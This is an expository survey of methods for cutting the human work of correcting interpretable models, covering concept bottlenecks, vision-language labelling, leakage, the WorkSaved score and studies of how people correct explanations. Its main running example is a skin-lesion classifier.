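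Lee and Teo's *RuleEdit* focuses on warning people before an edit does harm. The system helps therapists assess how well stroke patients raise a hand to the mouth. A neural network rates the movement, and so do three simple rules, each of which compares one measurement with two thresholds. When the rules disagree with the network, the screen shows the conflict. The therapist can then correct the rating, choose different rules or adjust the thresholds. RuleEdit averages the ratings of the rules and the network, so it can apply a new threshold without retraining.

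Before the user commits to a change, a preview estimates how it would affect accuracy for this patient and overall, and shows how the cases would shift relative to each other. Lee and Teo tested the system with 21 health professionals and students. Showing the conflicts improved the joint performance of person and AI by 14.16%. Participants' edits improved performance on the patient concerned by 36.38% with the preview and 11.50% without it.

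The preview helped people write better edits for individual patients, but even edits that helped one patient could make results worse when the researchers pooled them and applied them to everyone. For example, a threshold that suits a patient with a stiff shoulder may be wrong for one who leans forward to compensate for a weak arm.

Counting rules, like counting clicks, doesn't measure how long the work takes. A December 2025 study of customer churn (customers cancelling or leaving for competitors) used four human-written rules in place of eight. Four rules are probably quicker to read, but writing four good ones could take longer than accepting eight that a program has found.

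### Removing features inside a language model

A language model has no list of prototypes or rules to edit, so a program first has to find units that a person can understand. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do this with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their procedure, SHIFT, applies to a classifier that uses a language model's internal activity:

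1. The program estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's output and makes a short list of the important ones.
2. A person looks at the text on which each feature is active and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program switches off the irrelevant features for every input.

Marks and colleagues edited the features of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender coincided with profession, so no one could tell from the labels which of the two the classifier should use. A person can recognise a feature that responds to "she" and "her" and remove it without collecting any new biographies.

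The amount of human work depends on the number of features listed, not the number of biographies. But the person can only judge a feature well if she understands what it responds to. If a feature responds to both female pronouns and hospital vocabulary, switching it off removes evidence of nursing along with the gender shortcut. A shortcut spread over many weak features may not appear on the list.

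### When a global edit is worth making

A single edit can correct many cases only if their errors share a cause. One edit might fix 20 photographs if a ruler led to the same wrong prediction in each. But if a doctor corrects missed streaks on 20 photographs and finds that hair hid them in some, glare in others and blur in the rest, no single edit will fix them all. Looking through a random sample before editing also gives an estimate of how many cases the edit could repair, and whether that justifies the time needed to inspect the model.

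The part being edited should also have one meaning. A prototype's ten strongest matches may all show rulers while weaker matches show streaks, so the doctor should look at some of the weaker matches too. If she finds both, the prototype needs to be split before it is edited. A rule can have the same problem when it applies a single threshold to groups of patients who need different thresholds.

Finally, she should preview the edit on cases it wasn't designed for. A program can run the old and new versions on stored cases and list every prediction that changes. If 60 of 1,000 change, checking all seven signs on those lesions takes 70 minutes at 70 seconds per lesion, and she can ignore the other 940. The stored cases should include some without the suspected shortcut. If doctors will still correct concepts during use, the preview should test those corrections too, since a constraint on a single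 concept weight can make them useless.

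## Having another model do part of the annotation

A clinic can also put some of the questions to a vision-language model instead of a doctor. Such a model is trained on images and text together, so it can measure how well a photograph matches a phrase, or answer a question about the photograph. It could take over three of the doctor's tasks: marking regions the classifier should ignore, labelling the checklist signs in the training photographs, and correcting the predicted signs for a new patient's photograph. In published tests, these models marked obvious shortcuts well, but their concept labels were often unreliable, and in one test their corrections helped far less than those of an equally accurate expert.

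### Marking irrelevant regions

The gradient penalty needs a mask for every corrected photograph. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, replace the hand-drawn masks with one written description per class. Their method, LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, works like this:

1. The program selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident.
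2. An attribution method finds the pixels that raised the score for the image's class, and the program groups them into clusters by position.
3. A vision-language model, called the Critic, receives the image, its label, the clusters and the expert's description of the class. It writes an assessment of whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. A language model, called the Judge, turns each assessment into a yes-or-no verdict, guided by a few examples that a person has judged.
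5. The program combines the irrelevant clusters into a mask and retrains the classifier with the gradient penalty.

Step 1 is the opposite of uncertainty sampling and relies on shortcuts making a classifier confident. In one test, the shortcut was a letter that hospitals put on knee x-rays to show left or right. The letter appeared in 56% of the images with the most confident predictions, 25% of randomly chosen images, and 2% of the images with the least confident predictions.

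Half of the training images of healthy knees contained a letter, but only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees did. In the test data, letters were equally common in both groups. After the method processed 256 images, accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven runs, without lowering overall accuracy. The method also improved the worst group's accuracy on images of skin lesions with coloured patches, using 1,024 images.

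Marking those 1,024 photographs by hand would take 4.3 hours, at 4 seconds to look at each one and 11 to scribble on it, while the expert here wrote two short descriptions. The real saving may be smaller, because Friedrich and colleagues, using the same penalty, needed only a few dozen masks to overcome an artificial decoy. A doctor who stopped at 50 masks would spend about 13 minutes on them.

Results depend on the vision-language model. With GPT-4o, 87% of the clusters marked as irrelevant on the knee x-rays contained part of a letter. With GPT-5, all of them did, and the gain in the worst group rose to 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, only 42% did, and the gain was 9 points. These percentages don't account for letters the model missed. Eighteen people with a background in data science agreed with the choice of clusters in 88% of cases, but the study did not compare the time they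 spent with the time it takes to draw masks.

The method suits shortcuts that are separate from the real evidence. On the skin photographs, the Critic marked almost everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, including shadows and reflections that nobody had described. But if the classifier relies on the wrong colour inside the lesion, no cluster separates that colour from the lesion's shape. Koebler and colleagues add that some experts recognise a class by intuition and may struggle to describe it.

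Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, mark the relevant region instead. They give a vision-language model called WeCLIP+ a prompt such as "digit", and it produces a map M of where the digit is. Training then pushes the classifier's own heat map S towards M:

L = L_label + λ · D(S ‖ M)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two maps. For the first 11 or 13 passes through the data, the network learns only to match the maps. After that, it also learns the labels.

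| Test accuracy | Labels only | Gradient penalty with supplied masks | Language-guided maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoy squares | 52.8% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 0.1% | 0.1% | 64.9% |

On the decoy squares, the language-guided maps came close to the supplied masks. However, the background prompts included "corner", "patch" and "box", so someone already knew what the shortcut looked like. On the coloured digits, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set reversed the colours. Masks can't remove a shortcut that covers the digit itself, so Yang and colleagues reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's edge to direct the network towards shape. They made that choice knowing that colour was the problem. The method therefore saved time drawing masks, but people still had to find the shortcut themselves.

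### Labelling concepts for training

Checking seven signs in 2,022 photographs would take a dermatologist about 39 hours. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a way to build a bottleneck without any such labels:

1. The program creates a list of concepts and filters out unsuitable ones.
2. It runs the training images through an existing network, and separately scores how well each image matches each concept.
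3. It trains a layer with one output per concept to reproduce those scores.
4. It trains a final layer, with most weights at zero, to predict the label from the concept outputs.

The scores come from CLIP, a vision-language model that converts images and phrases into vectors. The score for concept j is the cosine similarity between the image x and the phrase tⱼ:

cⱼ = sim(E_image(x), E_text(tⱼ))

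A photograph gets a high score for "irregular streaks" if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for that phrase, and nobody checks whether the photograph shows irregular streaks.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* applies a similar procedure to chest x-rays. GPT-4o proposed the concepts, and a program dropped any that were longer than 50 characters, nearly identical to a class name or another concept, or dissimilar to every training image. A version of CLIP trained on medical images then scored how well each remaining concept matched each image. The program split each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. This clustering produces two groups even if a concept is absent from almost every image, so the number of "present" labels may not reflect how common the concept is.

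Other designs get a yes-or-no answer directly. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, also returns a box around what it finds, and a program can use the box to discard weak matches. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, can answer a question about each concept.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from Grounding DINO, LLaVA and CLIP with existing concept labels. It measured precision, the share of "present" labels that are right, and recall, the share of present concepts that the model finds. On bird photographs, Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. On celebrity photographs, LLaVA did best, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP had the highest precision, at 32%,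 with a recall of 30%.

These models had very probably seen words for colours and shapes in training, so Debole and colleagues suspect the pictures were too unlike the training images. Close-up photographs of skin lesions also look different from everyday ones. A model's success with birds is therefore weak evidence of how well it would label irregular streaks in a lesion.

### Good label predictions from bad concepts

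A developer may not notice poor concept labels, because the bottleneck can still predict the final label well. Debole and colleagues compared ordinary bottlenecks with label-free ones, using the same list of concepts for both:

| Data | Concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Existing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Coloured shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
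| Celebrities | Existing | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Existing | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The AUC values below 0.5 are suspicious because they are worse than guessing, so they are safer for comparing the models than as absolute scores. The label-free models predicted concepts much worse than the others in all three tests, but predicted labels about as well.

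Leakage can explain some of this. To measure it, the researchers start with the concept that is least related to the label and add the others one at a time. At each step, they train one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's predicted values. If the predicted values are better at predicting the label, they must contain extra information about it. The score averages these gaps over all k steps, counting negative ones as zero:

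LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ max(gap, 0)

Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1. If the skin classifier could still predict melanoma accurately from only the least informative signs, that would indicate leakage.

Machine labels don't always increase leakage. On the birds, the label-free model leaked less than the ordinary one. On the celebrity photographs, however, a bottleneck trained on LLaVA's labels had a leakage score of 0.99, even though its labels were the most accurate there. Checking label accuracy is therefore not enough to rule out leakage.

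A small number of expert labels may improve the machine's labels. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label every concept on a few images. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes similar predictions for similar inputs, then uses the vision-language model's vectors to extend those labels to the other images. Even with as little as 1% of the data annotated, the resulting bottleneck predicted concepts more accurately than bottlenecks guided only by a vision-language model. For the seven-point dataset, 1% is 20 photographs, or 140 judgements, which would take about 23 minutes at ten seconds per judgement. However, a rare sign might not appear in any of those 20 photographs, so a clinic would probably need to label more.

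### The robots benchmark

To find out what happens when people correct machine-labelled concepts, researchers need to know the true concept values and the true rule. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore generated pictures of robots, alongside a second benchmark made of Sudoku boards. The model has to decide whether each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". There are 7,680 possible robots, each with nine body parts that can vary. The type depends on

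score = 6 × (closed mouth + round head + round body + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A robot with a positive score is usually a Glorp. For example, one with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and none of the other features scores 3.5. Knees lower this to 0.5, which still makes it a Glorp with a probability of 89%. Elbows as well would lower it to −1.5, and it would almost certainly be a Drent.

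The researchers trained models with several sets of concepts. One set has the seven true concepts, which include everything in the rule except elbows. Another has the twelve concepts that annotators would list after looking at the training pictures. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but only six appear in training, so the annotators' list has a separate concept for each of those six instead of one for "pointy". A third set has the same twelve concepts with labels from CLIP. In two more sets, models also chose the concepts.

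### Corrections can't supply a missing concept

In the test pictures, 40% of the robots have one of the four unseen foot shapes. With the annotators' list, the correct value for all six foot concepts is "absent" for these robots, so the label predictor has no information about whether their feet are pointy. After a program had corrected every concept, the bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. With the seven true concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%.

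An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% on all the robots, about two points more than the fully corrected bottleneck with the annotators' list. The researchers also tried three designs that pass extra image information to the label predictor, but none beat the ordinary network, even after corrections. In one of them, the concept embedding model, the vectors encoded the unseen foot shapes, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

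As with any missing concept, someone has to change the list. Here they would replace the six questions about particular shapes with one about whether the feet are pointy or flat, which also makes the concept less work to check. The equivalent in the skin classifier would be a list of particular streak patterns that omits one common in the clinic's own patients.

### Correct answers can make a label-free model worse

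The next table shows accuracy when a program supplied true concept values. The models in both rows use the annotators' twelve concepts but learned from different concept labels.

| Training labels | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

The model trained on CLIP's labels lost an average of 14.7 points over the three levels of correction. It did little better than guessing between the two types when every concept was corrected.

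To test why corrections lowered accuracy, Skirzyński and colleagues corrected the model with its own answers. If the model leaned towards "round head", the program set "round head" to present, which overwrote the score but kept the same yes-or-no answer. Among the corrected robots, this lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 when the program used the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from overwriting the scores.

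This happens because of leakage, in which the label predictor has learned to use small differences between CLIP's graded scores. For example, two robots might both score high enough to count as having a "round head", but the slightly higher score might be more typical of Glorps. An intervention replaces both scores with the same fixed high value, which erases the difference. The label predictor then has to rely on the concept values themselves, which it had not learned to use properly.

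The same thing happened on the public dataset for the seven-point melanoma checklist. A bottleneck trained on clinicians' labels was right in 69.0% of cases before corrections and 83.8% after a program had corrected all seven signs. The label-free model started slightly higher, at 69.7%, but fell to 62.4% after one correction and 60.0% after two, and recovered only to 68.8% after all seven. A clinic that compared the two models only before corrections would choose the one that is less accurate after them. In a single run on photographs of 25 bird species, corrections lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised the other model's from 39.6% to 70.6%.

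### Answering interventions with a language model

A language model can also take the doctor's place when the classifier is in use. To test this, the researchers used bottlenecks trained on true concept values, which do improve with correct answers. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that accepts images, with a simulated expert. Both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers produced 42% of the accuracy gain that perfect answers would have, while the language model's produced only 11%.

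The expert was 80% accurate on every concept, but the language model was only 50% accurate on knees, which is no better than guessing. If it averaged 80% over the seven true concepts, it must have averaged about 85% on the other six. But the classifier's detector also failed on knees, so knees needed correcting most often.

When the researchers swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the results swapped too. With the seven true concepts and up to one correction per robot, accuracy had been 88.6% with the expert's answers and 83.9% with the language model's. After the swap, it was 84.0% with the expert's other answers and 88.5% with the language model's other answers. Without any corrections, it was 84.5%.

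A language model's average accuracy over all concepts is a poor basis for choosing whether it or a doctor should answer. A sign too faint for the classifier to detect may also be too faint for another model given the same photograph. A doctor who can examine the patient, or has a better image, can answer questions that both models get wrong. The clinic should measure the language model's accuracy on the questions that the selection rule selects for it.

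A developer might respond to an unreliable concept by limiting its influence. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight for knees to be zero or positive, which seems harmless because both types of robot can have knees. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before corrections the restricted model did better on the test pictures because it ignored the knee detector, which was no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model, which ended up more accurate. The restricted model gained less because it could not use corrections to knees, the concept where a person could help most.

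### Machine drafts and human review

A clinic can instead have a model label every case and have people check only the doubtful labels. In the pipeline described in *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a second model, the critic, estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review as many cases as the budget B allows.

They compare several ways to choose those cases. Thresholding reviews the ones with the highest estimated error. Normalisation draws cases at random, with case i having a review probability of

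πᵢ = B · ε̂ᵢ / Σ ε̂

where ε̂ᵢ is its estimated probability of error. Suppose five labels have estimates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and there is time to review one. Thresholding always picks the first. Normalisation gives the five cases probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10.

The reviewed cases can also adjust for errors among those that nobody reviewed. If ℓᵢᵐ is the training loss with the machine's label and ℓᵢ the loss with the human label, the pipeline trains on

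L = (1/N) · Σ [ℓᵢᵐ + (ℓᵢ − ℓᵢᵐ) · δᵢ / πᵢ]

where δᵢ is 1 for a reviewed case and 0 otherwise. In the example, a correction to the second case would count four times, because only one such case in four gets a review. On average, this gives the same loss as human labels for everything.

With a small budget, however, the review probabilities become very small and a few corrections get very large weights. On photographs of cars, normalisation gave an accuracy of 11.5%, compared with 87.9% when humans labelled every case. Thresholding reached 86.0%. It gives every reviewed case a weight of 1, which is equivalent to replacing the labels of those cases. But cases below the threshold are never reviewed, so mistakes that the critic rates as safe stay in the data.

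With the best loss for each dataset, accuracy was within 1.7 points of full human labelling on five of six datasets and 3.3 points lower on the sixth. People reviewed 10% to 34% of the cases. Lin and colleagues set each dataset's review budget equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate, which they could calculate only because human labels existed for every case. They measured human effort by the number of labels rather than the time spent, and doubtful cases may take longer than average to label.

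One recommended way to choose the two models is to test several on a small human-labelled set, then use the best as the annotator and the second best as the critic. A different model was usually better at finding the annotator's errors than the annotator itself was. Using different models helps less if both fail on the same concept, as the detector and the language model did on the robots' knees.

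How the software presents doubtful labels can also affect how quickly and accurately people correct them. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, asked 120 people to correct boxes that a model had drawn around objects in driving photographs. Half of them saw each box edge coloured by how uncertain its position was. This group took 24.8 seconds per image, compared with 26.7 for the others, and their boxes overlapped slightly better with the true ones (89.0% compared with 88.3%). Without the colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already accurate and leave the uncertain ones alone. The time saving was not significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between participants, but it was clearer on harder images.

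### Auditing machine labels concept by concept

Published error rates can't tell a clinic which machine labels to trust, because they depend on the images and the concepts, and newer models have replaced most of those in these tests. A doctor can measure the error rates on the clinic's own photographs:

1. She labels every sign on a random sample of photographs without seeing the machine's answers, which could influence hers.
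2. A colleague labels some of the same photographs. If the two often disagree about a sign, they should agree on a definition before judging the machine.
3. A program calculates precision and recall for each sign, overall and separately for benign and suspicious lesions. If the machine reports absent streaks mainly on suspicious lesions, its labels contain information about the diagnosis.
4. For each sign, the clinic decides whether to use the machine's labels, have a doctor review the doubtful ones, or have a doctor label them all.
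5. After training, a program overwrites the model's concept values with its own rounded answers. If accuracy drops, the label predictor depends on leaked information.
6. The program then puts the doctor's labels into the model for photographs kept out of training. Accuracy should rise.

The results for 100 photographs might look like this:

| Sign | Present | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Decision |
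|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 96% | Use machine labels |
| Irregular streaks | 30 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 50% | 80% | Review doubtful labels |
| Regression structures | 10 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 10% | 88% | Doctor labels all |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. The labels for regression structures are 88% accurate, higher than those for streaks, but the machine found only one in ten of the cases where the structures were present. Labeling them absent in every photograph would be 90% accurate.

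At ten seconds per judgement, a person needs 1.9 hours to label seven signs on 100 photographs. For the other 1,922 photographs in the seven-point dataset, labelling regression structures by hand takes 5.3 hours, and reviewing a quarter of the model's streak labels takes 1.3 hours. If the model's labels for the remaining four signs are as reliable as those for the veil, the total is about 8.6 hours, compared with 39 hours for labelling everything by hand.

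A sample of 100 leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare signs. Finding 18 of 20 veils is consistent with a true recall from 68% to 99%, so the doctor should label more photographs before relying on the machine for a sign that often decides the diagnosis. For streaks, she should also check some labels that the critic rated safe. If many of those are wrong, the critic is missing the same errors as the annotator, and she should label the streaks herself.

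## Checking that human effort was really saved

The audit plan for the seven-point dataset cut labelling from 39 hours to 8.6, but both figures are based on assumed times. Before a clinic counts the difference as saved, it has to show that the results are still good enough and that people really worked fewer hours, including time spent on cases the model left for them to decide.

### The WorkSaved score

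Skirzyński and colleagues designed WorkSaved for systems that label routine cases alone and defer the rest to a person. The model abstains when its label probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. A developer sets τ on validation data so that the labels the model does give reach a target accuracy, such as 99%. Coverage is the share of cases that the model labels. When a person checks a few concepts in a deferred case, the model may become certain enough to label that one too, so coverage rises. The score subtracts the cost of those checks:

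WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts checked per case

Suppose the skin classifier defers 40% of lesions, a doctor checks two of the seven signs on each of these, and coverage rises from 60% to 75%. WorkSaved is then 0.75 − 0.4 × 2/7 = 0.64, compared with 0.60 without any checks.

### The Sudoku benchmark

Skirzyński and colleagues tested the score by having models check completed Sudoku boards, a task in which every step of human work is easy to count. A board is valid if each row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. That gives 27 yes-or-no concepts, one for each row, column and block.

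The dataset had 1,000 generated boards, half of them valid, with 600 used for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. A program made each invalid board by making up to nine changes to a valid one, such as swapping two numbers within a column. Each board became an image with printed starting digits, a handwritten solution and small candidate numbers in some of the cells. The images came in two resolutions, 50 and 10 pixels per cell, and the handwriting is hard to read at 10. A program read the digits, and the models used its readings as input.

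Small reading errors added up. At 50 pixels, the program read 99.7% of the digits correctly and the standard bottleneck got 97.5% of the concepts right, but a quarter of the boards still had at least one wrong concept. At 10 pixels, 92.3% of the concepts were right, and 59% of the boards had at least one wrong.

The table shows WorkSaved, in per cent, at 50 pixels with a target accuracy of 99%. Each figure is a mean over ten runs with its standard error.

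| Model | No checks | Up to 3 checks per deferred board | All concepts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 79.8 ± 5.9 | 81.9 ± 6.6 | 74.5 ± 11.9 |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5 ± 9.5 | 80.5 ± 9.3 | 86.1 ± 9.6 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 79.5 ± 2.6 | 80.3 ± 2.4 | 80.5 ± 2.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 53.1 ± 11.8 | 67.1 ± 12.5 | 58.0 ± 13.8 |
| Ordinary network | 2.6 ± 0.8 | – | – |

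With up to three checks per deferred board, the standard bottleneck covered 84.0% of the boards. Subtracting the checks, which were 2.1% of all the concepts, gives 81.9%. For 1,000 boards, that is 840 labelled boards and about 570 checks. With every concept checked, coverage was 88.5% and the checks were 14.0% of all the concepts, or 885 labelled boards and about 3,780 checks. The additional 45 boards therefore took about 3,200 more checks, or 71 each, while checking a board entirely by hand takes 27.

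These averages are uncertain. The fall from 81.9% to 74.5% is smaller than the standard error of the second figure, and Skirzyński and colleagues don't report it as significant. They compared the same ten runs with and without checks, and found that up to three checks significantly improved the probabilistic and energy-based bottlenecks but not the standard one. The probabilistic bottleneck's gain was less than one percentage point. Only the concept embedding model gained significantly from checking everything.

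The concept embedding model's average also combines two very different outcomes. In one of its ten runs, no threshold reached the 99% target on the validation boards, so the model deferred every board and the run counted as zero. Average coverage with every concept checked was 89.5%, so the other nine runs must have averaged about 99%. A clinic that trains only one model could therefore get nearly full coverage or none.

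The best number of checks depends on the target and the image quality. At targets of 90% and 95%, checking all the concepts saved at least as much work as checking three for every model. At 10 pixels and a 99% target, the standard bottleneck did best with eight checks per deferred board. A developer who chose the number of checks on the validation boards would have lost only about half a point on the test boards, so a clinic can choose it with stored cases before asking doctors for any time.

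### Why checking everything scored worse

Someone who has checked all 27 rules knows whether the board is valid. But the standard bottleneck deferred 11.5% of the boards even after all the checks, and WorkSaved counts each of these as a full manual review on top of the checks already made. If checking all 27 rules counted as finishing the board, the score couldn't have fallen below the 79.8% it had without checks, because fully checking the 20.2% of boards that the model deferred would subtract at most 20.2 points from 100 and leave none to review.

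The model kept deferring because its label predictor adds up evidence from the 27 concepts. Every invalid board in the benchmark breaks at least two rules. When a board broke exactly two, with the other 25 satisfied, the predictor gave an average probability of 0.89 that the board was valid, even though one broken rule makes a board invalid. A developer who knows this can write it into the model instead of having the model learn it. In a separate test, Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels. The bottleneck with the written rule lost no accuracy, while one with a learned predictor lost about five points and the ordinary network lost about twenty.

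They also tried counting a block check as twice the effort of a row or column check. The standard bottleneck's score with up to three checks hardly changed, at 81.2%, but its score with every concept checked fell to 69.9%. Much of that fall seems to come from the scale. A full check now counts as 36 units of effort instead of 27, and the points lost to checking rose by the same third, from 14.0 to 18.6. But each board that the model labels now saves 36 units as well, and the score doesn't include that extra saving. A clinic that uses its own times should divide them by the time for a full review. It has to measure those times, since the effort values in this test were made up.

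### From WorkSaved to hours

The score also leaves out the time needed to open a case. Suppose opening a photograph and its record takes 15 seconds and judging each sign takes 10, so a full review takes 85 seconds and 1,000 lesions take 23.6 hours. As before, the classifier labels 600 of them on its own, and two checks on each of the other 400 raise the number labeled to 750. The doctor still has to review the remaining 250.

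| Procedure | Doctor's time | Time saved | WorkSaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 400 without checks | 9.4 h | 60% | 60% |
| Two checks on each of the 400, and the other 250 come back later as new cases | 9.8 h | 59% | 64% |
| Two checks on each of the 400, and she finishes the other 250 while they are open | 7.4 h | 69% | 64% |

WorkSaved is the same for the last two rows, but the checks waste time in one and save two hours in the other. The difference is whether the software lets the doctor finish a case while it is still on her screen.

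Neither column includes the consequences of mistakes. If the classifier just meets its 99% target, it will get seven or eight of its 750 lesion labels wrong, and the clinic has to decide whether it can accept that.

### Fair comparisons

A method can take less work than labelling everything by hand and still be a poor use of people's time. The clinic should compare it with the other things they could do in the same hours.

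One alternative is to use those hours for ordinary labels. In the Sudoku test, the ordinary network covered only 2.6% of the boards, but it had learned from 600 labels, while the bottlenecks had 16,200 concept labels as well. On a valid board, those extra labels would take a person almost no extra time, because she has to check all 27 rules anyway to approve it. On skin lesions, they would take much more. If a diagnosis takes 20 seconds and labeling the seven signs takes another 70, a person could label either 400 photographs with both or 1,800 with a diagnosis only in ten hours, and a fair test would give the ordinary network all 1,800. Comparing methods at equal hours can change the result, as it did when Bearman and colleagues gave clicks and scribbles 60 hours each and clicks did better.

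A method that chooses which cases to correct should be compared with choosing cases at random. Younesian and colleagues' graph networks did about as well on average when the graphs to correct were chosen at random as when they were chosen by minimum explanation entropy. A developer who had compared the entropy strategy only with correcting every graph would have credited it with a saving that came simply from correcting fewer graphs.

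Retraining the last layer is another alternative that takes little human effort. The developer keeps the features the network has learned and refits only the final weights, using a small set of cases in which the shortcut isn't correlated with the label. This can work because networks that rely on shortcuts often learn genuine features too. For the coloured patches, someone would paste patches beside a hundred or so suspicious lesions, without marking any explanations. However, the clinic must already know what the shortcut is. When Donnelly and colleagues zeroed the weights of faulty prototypes and retrained the last layer, the model lost about as little accuracy as with Proto-RSet.

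Some methods need no explanation corrections at all. One is the method that Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIM*, which learns from image labels alone:

1. An image network processes the photograph in several stages, each with a coarser map of features than the one before.
2. At the later stages, a small added network produces a mask that keeps some regions of the map and sets the rest to zero.
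3. A classifier predicts the label from the regions that remain, and its errors train the masks along with the rest of the network.
4. On data with strong shortcuts, an extra penalty gradually shrinks the masks until they keep only about 35% or 25% of the area.

Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on bird photographs whose backgrounds match the class in the training images but not in the test images. They report that accuracy improved and that more of the attribution fell on the bird. If a correction method raised accuracy by five points on such data and AIM raised it by four, people's corrections would have added only one point.

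AIM relies on the conjecture that a network limited to a few regions will select the ones that generalise best. This could fail with the coloured patches. A patch is small enough to fit inside a mask that keeps a quarter of the image, and it predicts "benign" perfectly in the training data, so training on the labels does not discourage the network from using it. Someone also has to choose the mask size, which is hard without test images that are free of the shortcut.

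### People correcting explanations

Unlike a program that supplies stored answers, a person can get tired, start to trust the model too much or misread a blurred photograph. In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues found that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it and their estimate of its accuracy. A year later, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a model succeed early on relied on it too much and made more mistakes of their own, while people who saw it fail early underrated it. In explanatory interactive learning, the query strategy determines what a person sees first, so it could also affect the quality of their corrections.

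*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 people recruited online. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could decide when mistakes appeared.

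In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall in every group, but their accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 images and believed that the model had learned from their feedback between the sessions.

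The order made little difference. In the first experiment, the participants' boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face in all three groups. The clearest effect was on difficult images with a wrong box. There, the boxes of people who had seen many errors early on overlapped the model's box by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups, so they accepted slightly less of what the model proposed. Between sessions, the order had no effect on agreement with the model. The groups also gave nearly the same trust ratings in both experiments.

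Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of correction. However, their participants moved boxes that were already correct when they should have confirmed them. On difficult images where the model's box was exactly right, the participants' final box covered only 67% of the face.

The figures from the first experiment show when such errors would cancel out the benefit of human review. Participants' boxes covered 80% of the face when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong. Without any review, a right box covers 100%. The wrong boxes covered 12.5% on average, because half of them covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it. If a share a of the model's boxes is right, then

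coverage without review = a + 0.125(1 − a)

coverage with review = 0.80a + 0.69(1 − a)

With 60% of the boxes right, review raised the average from 65% to 76%. If 90% were right and people behaved the same way, review would lower it from 91% to 79%. The averages with and without review would be equal with 74% of the boxes right (a = 0.74). Unblurred photographs and more time would probably move that point. Corrections can still make a good model worse, and this won't show up in tests with a simulated user that always gives the right answer.

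The experiment says little about time. Every image had the same six-second limit, and the researchers measured accuracy, agreement and trust but not workload.

### Experts and lay people correcting concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* reports two studies in which people could change a bottleneck's concept values with sliders. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. In every game after the first, a model recommended a move based on concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. The model was 98.9% accurate for half of the participants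 and 81.3% accurate for the other half.

Many people never used the sliders. Seven of the 12 experts made 93 changes, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders made 243. The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the person moved a concept once and set it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 48 of the experts' changes and 83 of the players' were corrections. The others seem to have been attempts to see how the model would respond, or adjustments by people who weren't sure of the right value. Only 14 of the experts' changes and 29 of the players' altered the model's label. Counting every slider movement as a correction would therefore overstate how much correcting people did.

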